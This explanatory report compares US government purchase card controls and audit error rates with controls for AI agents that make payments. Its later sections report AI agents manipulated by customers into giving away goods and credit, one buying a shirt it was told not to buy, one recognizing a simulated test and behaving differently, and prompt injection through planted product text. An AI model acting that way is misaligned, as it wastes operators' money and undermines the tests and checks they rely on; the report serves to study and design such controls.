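# Lessons from government purchase card programs for delegating spending to AI agents

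## How government purchase cards work and how an AI agent pays

A government purchase card is a charge card that a public agency issues to an employee for official purchases. The agency pays the bill. Hundreds of thousands of US federal employees hold one. They use it mostly for small things, such as office supplies, tools or medical items for veterans' hospitals, which they can buy without a contracting officer, the official with legal authority to sign contracts for the government. This saves paperwork, but it also lets people whose main job is something else spend public money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the inspectors general, the independent auditors and investigators inside the agencies, have published findings on card misuse since at least 2002.

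An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions, which now include payments. Its operator, the person or organization it spends for, has to decide how much it may spend, with which sellers, and who checks. Federal agencies have been settling the same questions for their employees for more than thirty years, so their record is worth studying. The comparison needs care, though, because a cardholder (the employee authorized to buy with the card) who steals can be fired or imprisoned, and an AI agent can't.

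### Why agencies adopted the cards

Before purchase cards, an office that wanted printer toner sent a written request to a contracting officer, who reviewed it, collected signatures, placed the order and processed the paperwork, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress, *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* (2019). In 1982 President Reagan ordered agencies to simplify small purchases, which then meant anything up to $25,000. Several agencies tested a commercial credit card in 1986. In 1989 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, awarded the first government-wide card contract. Growth was slow at first. Government Executive's *Sudden Impact* (1997) reports that 10,000 cards were in circulation that year, with only $460,000 charged to them.

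In the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, Congress created the micro-purchase threshold, the dollar amount up to which a federal employee may buy without seeking competing quotes ($2,500 at first, several times that today). Below the threshold, the buyer only had to judge that the price was reasonable, and parts of the Buy American Act and the Small Business Act no longer applied. More than 90 percent of the government's purchases, by number, fell under $2,500. On the day he signed the Act, President Clinton also ordered agency heads to expand card use and to pass the new authority down to the offices that would use the goods. Card spending grew from $527 million in fiscal year 1993 to $19.5 billion in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service.

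GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) reports that agencies made 19.5 million card purchases worth $17.3 billion in fiscal year 2014. Micro-purchases made up 95 percent of the transactions and about half of the spending, averaging roughly $470 each. Newer official totals mostly combine purchase cards with travel cards and fleet cards, which pay for vehicle fuel. For all three types, GSA reported 82 million transactions, 4.2 million accounts and $39.4 billion in spending in fiscal year 2025. *GSA SmartPay® Program Update*, by GSA's charge card director, David J. Shea, counts 20.3 million purchase card transactions on 709,036 accounts in fiscal year 2023. Shea's totals also imply purchase card spending of about $22 billion a year since late 2018. The banks supply these data, and GSA warns in its *Statistics and Reports* that it has not verified them.

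On an archived page titled *Benefits*, GSA estimated that the purchase card saves $1.7 billion a year in administrative costs, or $70 per transaction, compared with a written purchase order. Older estimates range from $54 per transaction, in a 1994 study that GAO cited, to $92.60, from the Army Audit Agency in 1997. The Army's auditors also found that processing time fell from six hours to two. The $1.7 billion figure looks high because it requires about 24 million card purchases a year, more than agencies made in fiscal years 2011, 2014 or 2023, and because the alternative today is unlikely to be a 1990s paper purchase order. Still, $70 is more than a sixth of the price of a $400 order, and even a much smaller saving would favor the card, provided that losses from bad purchases, which GSA's estimate does not count, don't cancel it out.

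### Who runs the program

The division of labor below follows GSA's *Agency/Organization Program Coordinators (A/OPCs) Purchase Training* and the rulebook from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Appendix B to Circular No. A-123* (2019). OMB is the White House office that oversees how agencies manage money.

| Party | Job |
|---|---|
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Negotiates and administers the contracts with the banks, since 1998 under the name SmartPay |
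| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Writes the card rules for all executive agencies |
| Bank (Citibank or U.S. Bank) | Opens accounts, gets sellers paid, invoices the agency, supplies transaction data |
| Program coordinator | Sets up an agency's accounts and their limits, monitors use, suspends or cancels cards |
| Cardholder | Buys, keeps the records, disputes wrong charges |
| Approving official | Reviews a cardholder's purchases and approves them for payment; usually the cardholder's supervisor |
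| Billing office | Pays the bank's invoice |

Each agency chooses its bank, decides which employees get cards and writes its own detailed policy within OMB's rules. In those rules, "must" marks a requirement without exceptions, "should" marks a requirement that applies unless it is irrelevant to the agency, and "may" marks a good practice that is optional for managers. The banks pay agencies refunds that rise with spending and with speed of payment. These refunds totaled $471 million across all card types in fiscal year 2025. Because faster payment earns a larger refund, an agency has a small incentive to pay before it has settled every query.

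### One $400 purchase by an employee

Suppose the maintenance shop on an Army base needs a $400 set of cordless tools. This is an ordinary order. The average order on GSA's online buying platforms was $326 in fiscal year 2025, according to GSA's *Commercial Platforms Program FY25 Program Highlights*.

The first controls are in place before the request is made. The program coordinator has already obtained a written delegation of purchasing authority for the cardholder, proof of training, and an application approved by the supervisor. The coordinator has also set limits in the bank's system on the dollar amount per purchase, the dollar amount per month, the number of transactions, and the kinds of seller allowed. The limit on sellers relies on the merchant category code (MCC), a four-digit code that card networks use to label a seller's line of business.

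A mechanic now asks for the tools in writing. If the request is spoken instead, OMB wants the cardholder to record who made it, the item, the quantity, the estimated cost and the date. Under the Army's list of *Cardholder Duties and Responsibilities*, the cardholder then confirms that the tools meet a legitimate government need, reports anything odd to the approving official (whom the Army calls the "billing official"), and gets that official's approval before buying. OMB is less strict. It lets each agency decide whether to require advance approval in general, and says only that agencies "should" require it when cardholders buy on their own initiative.

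The cardholder then chooses a seller. A $400 purchase needs no competing quotes, but the cardholder has to check whether federal rules require a particular source, and should rotate among sellers where practicable. When the seller runs the card, the bank checks the charge against the coordinator's limits and permitted categories, then approves or declines it. This is the only step where a machine can stop the purchase, and every other check depends on a person following the policy.

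Someone other than the cardholder should receive the tools and record their arrival, since an employee who both orders and receives goods can take them home. The cardholder uploads the receipt and, at the end of the billing cycle, matches it to the bank statement. Army cardholders have three business days to do this. OMB's outer limit is thirty days, and the approving official also has thirty days. OMB never allows cardholders to approve their own transactions. The official needs the receipt because statements seldom list items, so a $400 charge at a hardware store could be for tools or a barbecue.

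Finally, the billing office pays the bank for many purchases at once. The seller has already been paid by then. When the approving official approves a purchase "for payment", that means the agency's payment to the bank, so a refusal does not undo the sale. The agency can dispute the charge, normally within 90 days of the transaction, or try to recover the money from the cardholder. Otherwise it bears the loss, because it is liable for everything on the account. Program coordinators and inspectors general may later examine the records for patterns that can't be seen in any single receipt, such as a split purchase, where one purchase is divided into several charges to keep each under a limit.

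### Controls that prevent, detect and deter

The steps in that purchase protect money in different ways. A preventive control stops a payment before money moves, as when the bank declines a charge above the cardholder's limit. A detective control finds a bad payment afterwards. The standard example is the approving official's comparison of the statement with the receipts. A deterrent control works only because the buyer fears the consequences of getting caught. One example is GSA's policy on convenience checks, which are paper checks drawn on a card account. An employee who misuses them loses both the checks and the card, and the agency refers the case for discipline.

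The same step can be more than one kind of control. Monthly review finds bad purchases, and it also discourages them, since cardholders know it is coming. The Congressional Research Service reports that a GAO director told the Senate that opportunities for fraud arise when cardholders know nobody is properly reviewing their purchases. An operator who reviews an AI agent's statement every month will find the bad charges, but has no grounds to assume that the prospect of review made the agent more careful.

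### The same purchase by an AI agent

The simplest way for a private company to let an AI agent buy the same $400 tool set is to give it a virtual card, which is a card number without the plastic. Companies were doing this before anyone sold a product for it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reported that customers of the financial technology company Mercury had already been giving its ordinary virtual cards to agents, according to chief executive Immad Akhund. Mercury launched cards made specifically for agents on August 11, 2026, and its competitor Ramp issues something similar through Visa.

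Card networks are also developing ways for AI agents to pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets an AI assistant buy on a customer's behalf, for instance by watching ticket prices and buying within a set budget. Mastercard then launched Agent Pay for Machines, a companion network for payments between machines, on June 10, 2026 (Weiss, 2026, *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*). In Mastercard's example, the owner of a new flower shop tells an agent to set up the shop's website, and the agent buys the domain name, hosting and images.

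The underlying payment tools predate the AI agents that now use them. Federal agencies can already get single-use accounts from the SmartPay banks. Each account has its own number, a limit equal to the exact payment, an expiry date and blocks on categories of seller.

Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, the payment company's guide for developers, describes how the purchase works. The operator creates a single-use virtual card with a $400 limit and a permitted category, such as hardware suppliers. The operator can also attach notes to the card identifying the agent, the order and the intended seller. The agent finds the tools and enters the card number at the seller's checkout. Before the charge goes through, Stripe sends the operator's server the amount, the seller's name and category, and the attached notes. The server can check, for example, that the seller matches the task and that the agent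 has not attempted an unusual number of payments, then approve or decline the charge. By default, it has two seconds to respond before Stripe applies the card's standing rules. A human reviewer can't respond that quickly, so in practice human judgment has to go into the rules beforehand or into a separate approval step before the agent reaches the checkout.

Stripe cancels the card after use. A day or two later the charge settles, and the operator can match it to the order using the notes. The final charge can exceed the card's hard limit because sellers can settle for more than the amount approved. In Stripe's example, a $75 approval becomes a $92 charge. The operator then has to notice the difference and file a dispute within the 110 days Stripe allows. In the purchase card example, a colleague receives the tools and confirms that they arrived. This process has no such check, so an operator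 who wants one has to add it.

Providers differ on how much of the control over spending an agent may handle. Stripe lets some customers ask an agent to create cards, and suggests that agents scan spending for anomalies and dispute overcharges. Mercury's *Agent cards* describes a stricter division, much closer to the federal separation between coordinator and cardholder. Only a human can create an agent card, change its limit or unfreeze it. An agent can read the numbers of the agent cards assigned to it. It can also create ordinary virtual cards through Mercury's programming interface, but cannot read their numbers. A runaway agent can therefore spend no more than the combined limits of its agent cards. Mercury's protection of a card number ends when the agent retrieves it, because the number is then stored wherever the agent runs, including the AI company's systems.

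The operator could also set the $400 limit with a mandate, a digitally signed record of what an AI agent is authorized to buy or pay. The operator might write "one set of cordless tools, at most $400, delivered by Friday" and sign the record with a private cryptographic key. The agent presents the mandate when paying, and the seller or payment company checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered a word or figure. Unlike a card limit, a mandate can name the goods. The card request in Stripe's example carries an amount and a seller but no list of items, so it would not stop the agent from buying the barbecue. But a mandate works only if the seller or payment company supports it, whereas Mercury's cards work on any website that takes Mastercard.

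A signature proves that the operator gave the agent authority, but not that the agent used it well. In *Mastercard wants AI agents to shop for you*, Umoh describes an agent that books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date while staying within budget. A spending limit would allow that purchase, and a mandate would catch the error only if the operator had included the travel date.

Federal purchase card rules currently assume that the buyer is a person. Under the regulation that GSA quotes in its training, agency heads delegate micro-purchase authority to agency employees and members of the armed forces, categories that don't include software. Army cardholders may release the account number only to a merchant processing a transaction, which, read literally, bars them from giving it to an AI agent. In April 2026, GSA asked industry for ideas for the next generation of SmartPay. Its announcement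 covers fraud prevention, better data and security, but doesn't mention AI agents.

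## Estimating how often cardholders' purchases go wrong

Anyone deciding how much to spend on controls needs some idea of how often purchases go wrong. Published figures for federal purchase cards run from zero to 98 percent. Much of the spread exists because the figures measure different things.

A control failure is a purchase for which someone skipped a required step or can't show that the step was done. An improper purchase is one that law, regulation or agency policy did not allow. OMB's definition, which GAO applied in its 2017 review, also includes purchases made for the wrong amount. Fraud is an improper purchase made through deliberate deception, usually for private gain.

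If the cardholder from the earlier example buys the $400 set of cordless tools for the maintenance shop but loses the written request, that is a control failure, and the Army still has its tools. If the cardholder ignores a rule that tools must come from a particular source, the purchase is improper, though the shop can still use them. If the cardholder invents a request and takes the tools home, it is fraud. A fraudulent purchase can pass every paperwork check, since a thief can have a receipt, a written request and the signature of a supervisor who read neither. A count of control failures will therefore include many purchases that cost the agency nothing, and may miss some thefts.

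### The dispute over $123 million

The inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT) issued the most recent large audit, covering fiscal years 2023 and 2024, on September 28, 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times' *DOT Has a $123 Million Purchase-Card Problem. DOT Disputes the Math* (2026), the auditors excluded their own office's purchases, leaving 382,188 transactions worth about $362.3 million. They sampled 107 and checked whether the cardholders had followed the required procedures and kept adequate documents. Forty-five of the transactions failed at least one required control. From this sample, the auditors projected that control failures affected about $123 million of purchases, or 34 percent of the total.

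For 21 purchases, worth $176,773, the cardholder had no record that an official had confirmed the money was available. Ten purchases, worth $280,775, broke the rules on competition. In one, a cardholder at the Federal Aviation Administration rented flight-training simulators for $10,920 and $39,880 without asking several vendors for bids. In five more cases, worth $14,706 together, employees with no authority to buy had hired a vendor and then passed the invoice to a cardholder. One purchase was split. By the definitions above, the missing confirmations are control failures, while the skipped competition and the unauthorized hiring look like improper purchases. The $123 million covers both, and the auditors did not say that anyone stole or wasted that amount.

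The auditors did, however, classify the $123 million as funds that the department could have put to better use. The department objected, arguing that the figure should be $280,775, based only on the ten purchases that broke the competition rules. The auditors kept their figure, answering that their projection also covered purchases without required approval, other breaches of procurement rules, and failures in the checks that follow a purchase.

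Neither figure is a usable estimate of loss. The department's figure, $280,775, is the total of ten invoices from a sample of 107. It is too low even for the one kind of failure it covers, because some of the 382,081 transactions the auditors didn't examine surely failed the competition rules too. The auditors' figure is a proper projection, but it measures control failures rather than losses. Calling it money that could have gone to better use implies that following the controls would have saved that money, but a purchase that lacked a confirmation of funds would usually have cost the same with one.

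The label "funds for better use" was also a choice. An audit of the same card program six years earlier by the department's office of inspector general (DOT OIG, 2020) found that 44 of 109 sampled transactions failed prescribed controls, and projected that result to $86.1 million of purchases. The official listing for that audit gives $0 as "funds for better use".

GSA and GAO had much the same argument in 2008. GSA complained that GAO had counted purchases as failures in its tests only because nobody had authorized them, even though some were appropriate. GAO replied that authorization is the main assurance that a purchase is valid, and that nobody can be sufficiently sure without it. Both points are sound, because GAO was measuring whether the controls worked, while GSA was worried that readers would take the result as a measure of how many purchases were bad.

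### How 45 of 107 became 34 percent

Forty-five is 42 percent of 107, but the auditors reported 34 percent. The figures differ partly because the sample was stratified, meaning the auditors divided the purchases into groups and sampled each group separately. They also differ because the 34 percent is a share of dollars ($123 million out of $362.3 million), whereas the 42 percent is a share of the sampled purchases.

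Auditors stratify their samples because a few large purchases account for much of the money. In the federal data that GAO analyzed for 2005 and 2006, purchases above $2,500 made up 3 percent of transactions and 44 percent of the dollars. A simple random sample of 107 purchases would contain about three that large. Auditors who want to draw conclusions about the money spent therefore sample more of the large purchases, and then have to correct for this in their estimates.

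An invented example shows how the correction works. Suppose an agency makes 99,000 small purchases worth $60 million and 1,000 large ones worth $20 million. Auditors sample 50 from each group. They find that 15 of the small purchases fail (30 percent) and 25 of the large ones (50 percent). They can now calculate three different rates:

- In the sample, 40 of 100 purchases failed, which is 40 percent. This figure describes only the sample, because large purchases make up half of it and 1 percent of the agency's buying.
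- By number of purchases, the estimate is 30 percent of 99,000 plus 50 percent of 1,000. That comes to 30,200 out of 100,000, or about 30 percent.
- By dollars, it is 30 percent of $60 million plus 50 percent of $20 million. That comes to $28 million out of $80 million, or 35 percent. (This assumes that within each group the failed purchases are of about average size.)

The Transportation Department's auditors very probably also sampled large purchases more heavily than small ones. The average transaction in their data was worth about $950, so a simple random sample of 107 would total around $100,000. The 45 failed purchases alone came to $778,977, or about $17,300 each. If large purchases also failed more often than small ones, the share of the department's transactions that failed a control would be lower than 34 percent, but the dollar figures don't show whether they did. The published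 numbers are therefore not enough to conclude that a third of purchases broke the rules.

### GAO's two government-wide reviews

GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008) examined two samples of 96 transactions each from the year ending June 2006. One came from more than 16 million purchases above $50, worth almost $14 billion in total. The other came from the roughly 600,000 purchases above $2,500, which was then the micro-purchase threshold. GAO asked the agencies to prove that each purchase had been properly authorized and that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods. For purchases above $2,500, proper authorization included evidence of competing quotes or a reason for not getting them.

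GAO estimated that 41 percent of all transactions failed at least one of two tests, authorization and independent receipt. The estimate is imprecise because the sample had only 96 purchases, and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 31 to 51 percent. Fifteen percent of transactions failed the authorization test and 34 percent failed the independent receipt test, with some failing both. Among the larger purchases, 48 percent failed at least one test, with an interval from 38 to 58 percent. Authorization failures were more common than receipt failures in this group, at 35 percent.

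The same report describes some lurid frauds, including one by a postmaster who charged two internet dating services to his card for 15 months. GAO found its examples partly by searching the data for suspicious purchases. It stated that its work could not determine the overall extent of fraud, so the 2008 review can't be used to estimate a fraud rate.

In 2017 GAO came closer to measuring all three rates at once. It sampled 300 transactions from more than 17 million micro-purchases made in fiscal year 2014, when the threshold was $3,000 for most goods. The sample included 100 transactions each from the Department of Defense, the Department of Veterans Affairs, and all other agencies in the review combined. This time GAO looked for a sales receipt, evidence of a request or advance approval, and the approving official's sign-off after the purchase.

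An estimated 22 percent of transactions (plus or minus 5 percentage points) lacked at least one of these. The rate was 23 percent at Defense and 13 percent at Veterans Affairs, where an online system tracks each purchase from order to approval. GAO thought the system might explain the lower rate.

Only five of the 300 purchases were improper, and GAO estimated the government-wide rate at 2 percent. One was a $2 charge that an official had approved by mistake. Another was a split purchase. In a third, the person who wanted some uniform items bought them, when the cardholder should have. The last two counted as improper because the agencies could produce no documents for them, so GAO could not tell whether anyone had authorized them or whether the charges were correct. GAO could not judge those two for fraud either, but it found no sign of fraud in the other 298.

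In the one review that measured both, control failures outnumbered improper purchases by about eleven to one. Even the improper purchases caused little demonstrable loss. The uniform items were presumably worn, and splitting a purchase breaks a rule but doesn't stop the agency from receiving the goods.

### Why the figures do not form a trend

The headline rates are not good evidence of a trend, for the reasons given in the table, although in date order they seem to fall by half between GAO's two reviews and then rise again.

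| Audit | Purchases sampled | What counted as a failure | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2008 | 96 above $50, government-wide | No authorization, or no independent receipt of the goods | 41% of transactions |
| GAO, 2008 | 96 above $2,500, government-wide | The same, with competing quotes as part of authorization | 48% of transactions |
| GAO, 2017 | 300 micro-purchases, government-wide | No sales receipt, no request or advance approval, or no sign-off afterwards | 22% of transactions |
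| DOT OIG, 2020 | 109 at one department | Any prescribed control | 38% of dollars |
| DOT inspector general, 2026 (from Bureaucracy Times) | 107 at one department | Any required control | 34% of dollars |

Much of the fall from 41 to 22 percent comes from a change in the test. The most common failure in the first 2008 sample was a lack of independent receipt of the goods. In 2017 GAO left this failure out of the 22 percent and reported it separately, at 28 percent. The 2017 sample also contained no large purchases, and GAO excluded the Department of the Interior from the government-wide figure because Interior did not require cardholders to document requests for most small purchases. An agency can lower its failure rate by dropping controls, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing the agency's rules.

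Where the two reviews tested roughly the same thing, their results differ only slightly, by no more than chance would produce. In 2008, 15 percent of transactions lacked authorization, with an interval from 8 to 23 percent. In 2017, 12 percent lacked a documented request or advance approval, plus or minus 5 points. The share lacking independent receipt was 34 percent in 2008 (25 to 44) and 28 percent in 2017 (plus or minus 7 points).

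Earlier GAO audits had found much higher rates. In 2002, as many as 87 percent of purchases at one Army location lacked independent receipt, and as many as 98 percent at one Navy location lacked authorization. GAO declined to attribute the lower government-wide rates of 2008 to better controls because each earlier audit had covered a single agency. Individual locations can easily have higher rates than the government as a whole.

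GAO described its 2017 result on fraud as an improvement on the past, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because the 2008 review did not measure a fraud rate. The evidence consists mainly of a second targeted search, in which GAO looked for the kinds of suspicious purchases it had found before, examined 20 of them closely, and judged none improper.

The Transportation Department offers the best chance of comparing estimates over time, because the same office has audited its card program repeatedly. DOT OIG's *DOT Use of Government Credit Cards* (2001) covered 785 transactions worth about $1.2 million. The auditors judged the purchases generally reasonable and valid but the controls weak, and they came across three frauds, one involving a stolen card number. The kinds of failure hardly changed between the 2013 and 2026 audits, which both reported split purchases and missing confirmations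 of funds. The estimated share of dollars affected went from 38 percent in 2013 to 34 percent in 2026. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of more than ten points, so the department's controls may have improved slightly, worsened slightly or stayed the same.

### Violation counts and risk ratings

Agencies also publish very low violation counts, but these include only the violations somebody noticed. The Environmental Protection Agency reported no purchase card violations from October 2025 through March 2026. Its inspector general, EPA OIG, had received no allegations of misuse and no information that contradicted the report, which is mildly reassuring. But EPA OIG had not audited, assessed or reviewed the agency's purchase cards in fiscal year 2025, which ended the day before this period began.

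Reported totals can also omit violations that someone noticed. DoD OIG's *DoD Reporting of Charge Card Misuse to OMB* (2018) traced the Defense Department's figures for the second half of fiscal year 2015. The military services had sent 1,043 cases of purchase card misuse to the office that compiled the report, but that office passed only 47 of them on to OMB.

Even the larger number works out to a much lower rate than sampling finds. Defense made about 5.4 million purchase card transactions in fiscal year 2014, so 1,043 cases in half a year is roughly one in 2,600, if the volume was similar in 2015. GAO estimated from a sample that about one in 50 purchases across the government was improper. The two figures cover different years and somewhat different offenses, but definitions are unlikely to explain a fifty-fold difference. Most improper purchases probably go unnoticed or are judged too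 minor to report.

Risk ratings come from separate assessments. The Government Charge Card Abuse Prevention Act of 2012 and OMB's rules require inspectors general to assess the risk of card misuse periodically and to audit as necessary (Commerce OIG, 2026). At the Department of Labor, the accounting firm KPMG rated the risk for fiscal year 2025 as very low. The department's inspector general, DOL OIG, published the rating but warned that it does not mean the cards are free of improper use or control deficiencies, which an audit might still find.

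A program can receive a mild risk rating and still have a high failure rate. HSToday's *OIG* describes an audit of the Department of Homeland Security's charge cards in fiscal year 2016. The inspector general rated the risk as moderate, but 37 percent of the Coast Guard purchases and procedures that the auditors tested did not comply with policy. A rating is a judgment about whether a program needs closer attention, and readers cannot convert "moderate" or "very low" into a number of bad purchases.

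### What a sample without fraud can rule out

In 2017, GAO found no sign of fraud in 298 purchases and no documents for two others. How much fraud this result rules out can be calculated, most easily for a simple random sample of 300 purchases that are all clean.

Let *p* be the true share of bad purchases. The chance that one randomly chosen purchase is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 300 are clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. If 1 percent of purchases are bad, the chance of a clean sample is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about one in twenty. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a clean sample rules out rates above 1 percent but not lower ones. With 17 million purchases a year, a 1 percent rate would mean 170,000 bad purchases.

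A common shortcut is to divide three by the sample size, which here gives an upper limit of 3/300, or 1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but the sample can't show how much lower. If one purchase in a thousand were fraudulent, or 17,000 a year, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 74 percent of the time. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, auditors would need to check the documents for about 3,000 purchases and find no fraud.

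Because GAO's sample was stratified, the ceiling on the rate of bad purchases is higher for any one part of the government. A hundred clean purchases from the Department of Defense would rule out only rates above 3 percent, or about 150,000 of the department's 5.2 million micro-purchases. The estimate also depends on auditors recognizing bad purchases. GAO judged purchases by their documents, which can be in perfect order even when the cardholder takes kickbacks from the seller.

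The sample of 300 purchases included five improper ones, so it gives a lower bound on the rate as well as an upper one. If the sample is again treated as a simple random one, five in 300 is consistent with a true rate of about 0.5 to almost 4 percent, or 90,000 to 650,000 improper purchases a year.

The same limits apply to testing AI agents. An operator who finds no errors in 300 test purchases has ruled out error rates above about 1 percent, provided that those purchases resemble the ones the agent will make later.

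### From rates to losses

Whether purchase cards look worthwhile depends on which rate of bad purchases is used. GSA estimates that the cards save $70 per transaction, and the average micro-purchase in 2014 was about $470. If every bad purchase were of average size and a total loss, the losses would cancel the savings once about 15 percent of purchases were bad.

Fraud at the 1 percent ceiling would cost $4.70 per purchase. Improper purchases at GAO's estimate of 2 percent would cost $9.40, even if the agency got nothing for its money. Both are well below GSA's figure of $70, which is old and probably too high, and they would still be well below it if it were cut in half. But someone who mistook the 22 percent of transactions with incomplete documents for losses would calculate a loss of about $103 per purchase and conclude that the government should take the cards away.

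This calculation is weakest at estimating the size of the worst cases. In one fraud from GAO's 2008 review, a cardholder at the Department of Agriculture paid more than $642,000 to a live-in boyfriend over six years. The department did not notice until a whistleblower came forward. The total equals nearly 1,400 average micro-purchases, but the payments would barely change any per-transaction error rate. An estimate of losses therefore needs both the error rate and the most that one buyer could take before anyone noticed.

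## Estimating how AI agents go wrong with money

Most of the public evidence on AI agents and money comes from companies that gave a model some cash and a business to run, then published the results. These trials show which failures can occur and how they happen. They don't provide an error rate like GAO's, because none of the companies tested a random sample of the agents' purchases against written rules.

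The failures fall into four kinds. An agent can misread its instruction, give in to a seller or to text planted for it to read, exceed its authority in pursuing its goal, or rapidly repeat the same error. Some incidents fit more than one kind.

### Trials with real money

The trials of 2025 are already dated, since the models in them are several generations old. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, put Anthropic's Claude model in charge of an office shop. The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, partly because employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Newer models (Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5), better tools and a requirement to research prices before quoting them largely ended the loss-making weeks. But the agent could not pay for anything itself, so every purchase still went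 through a human.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) removed that check. In December 2025, 69 employees each got an agent with $100 to trade used belongings with colleagues' agents. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval, and participants mostly thought the deals were fair.

Anthropic also ran parallel markets, without carrying out the deals, in which some people got the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less on average, about a fifth of the $12 median price. The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. Participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a seven-point scale with "fair" in the middle. An approving official who sees a plausible price on a receipt would probably miss this kind of loss too. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference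 to what buyers paid.

In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent running on Google's Gemini a $21,000 budget and a café in Stockholm with human baristas. About four weeks later, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported sales of $5,700 and spending of more than $16,000, some of it on setup.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test with fewer restraints. Seven leading models each got $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue.

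The newest trial is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money. Together they lost $2,742 and made 12 sales worth $825.91. Fable made 11 of those sales, but it advertised heavily, and only 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with the usual 4 percent or so for businesses run by people.

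Agents often left much of their budgets unspent, which offers some reassurance to an operator who fears that an agent will empty the account. The 15 businesses spent roughly $3,600 of their $15,000. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents spent about $360 of their $2,100, far less than the $2,800 cost of running the models. Most of them were idle much of the time, one for more than 40 hours. Astra lost the least in Andon Labs' trial, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little and sold nothing. However, the café's agent spent three quarters of its budget in a month, so an operator can't count on an agent to spend little.

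### Simulated shops

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock by email from suppliers, some of whom overcharge or go out of business, and deals with customers who demand refunds. Scores have risen fast. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.3 finished the year with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000.

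Researchers can run the same simulated year many times and read the model's reasoning along the way, so the simulation is useful for finding out what kinds of misconduct occur, but it is a poor guide to how often they would occur in ordinary buying. The model works under instructions that only its final bank balance counts, whereas an agent ordering one set of tools has much less to gain from cheating anyone.

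AI agents can also recognize that they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Andon Labs' account of a simulated run by Claude Fable 5.2. The model recalled details from the published paper on the simulation, treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, and came twelfth. Two weeks later, with real money, the same model was the only one that sold steadily. The two tasks differ in many ways, but the contrast is a reason to distrust error rates from tests that an agent can recognize.

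### Misreading the instruction

In Project Deal, an agent bought one participant a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had worked from an interview of less than ten minutes and could not ask him anything afterwards. It inferred his taste correctly and stayed within its budget. The purchase was a waste of money, but it would have passed a compliance test because the agent broke no rule. By the definitions auditors use, it was neither a control failure nor an improper purchase.

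An agent can also follow an instruction too closely. Faisal reports that in Andon Labs' December trial, Astra applied the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers.

Some misread instructions would matter less if the agent couldn't pay. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The shop accepts the order because the user gave the agent general access to the account weeks earlier. Only the AI company has the instruction not to buy.

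Cardholders and AI agents both sometimes order the wrong size or misunderstand a request. But a cardholder on an Army base can walk over to the maintenance shop and see that it already has the tools, while an agent has only the text and data that somebody has connected it to. An operator should therefore expect more duplicate and ill-fitting purchases when the written request lacks detail.

### Giving in to a seller or to planted text

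Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the most expensive single episode, at least on paper. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 managed one of the company's office vending machines and had declared a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1. One customer persuaded it to sell him $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and then to let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. The agent also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. It calculated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. It canceled orders only after someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable and it asked Andon Labs for guidance.

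Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated a vending agent into giving away its whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Anthropic tried to fix the problem in its shop by adding a second agent, a "CEO" that had to approve financial decisions. The CEO refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same underlying model and sharing its blind spots. Both also welcomed an employee's proposal for a contract locking in a January price for onions, until another employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

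Cardholders face the same pressure from people who want things, like the Transportation Department employees who hired vendors without authority and left a cardholder to pay. But cardholders deal mostly with colleagues they will keep working with. Andon Labs' vending agents served more than 500 people, and on most days people tried several times to trick each deployment. A customer who fails can rephrase the request and try again without penalty.

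Sellers can also manipulate an agent without talking to it, by planting instructions in a web page or product description that the agent will read. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 papers, protocol documents and incident reports, and derives 12 routes by which a fault in one part of a payment system can cause damage in another, such as planted text leading to an unauthorized transfer. It marks some routes as more speculative because few works document them directly. The review is a good checklist for designing controls, but it contains no count of purchases, so it can't be used to estimate how common any of these attacks is.

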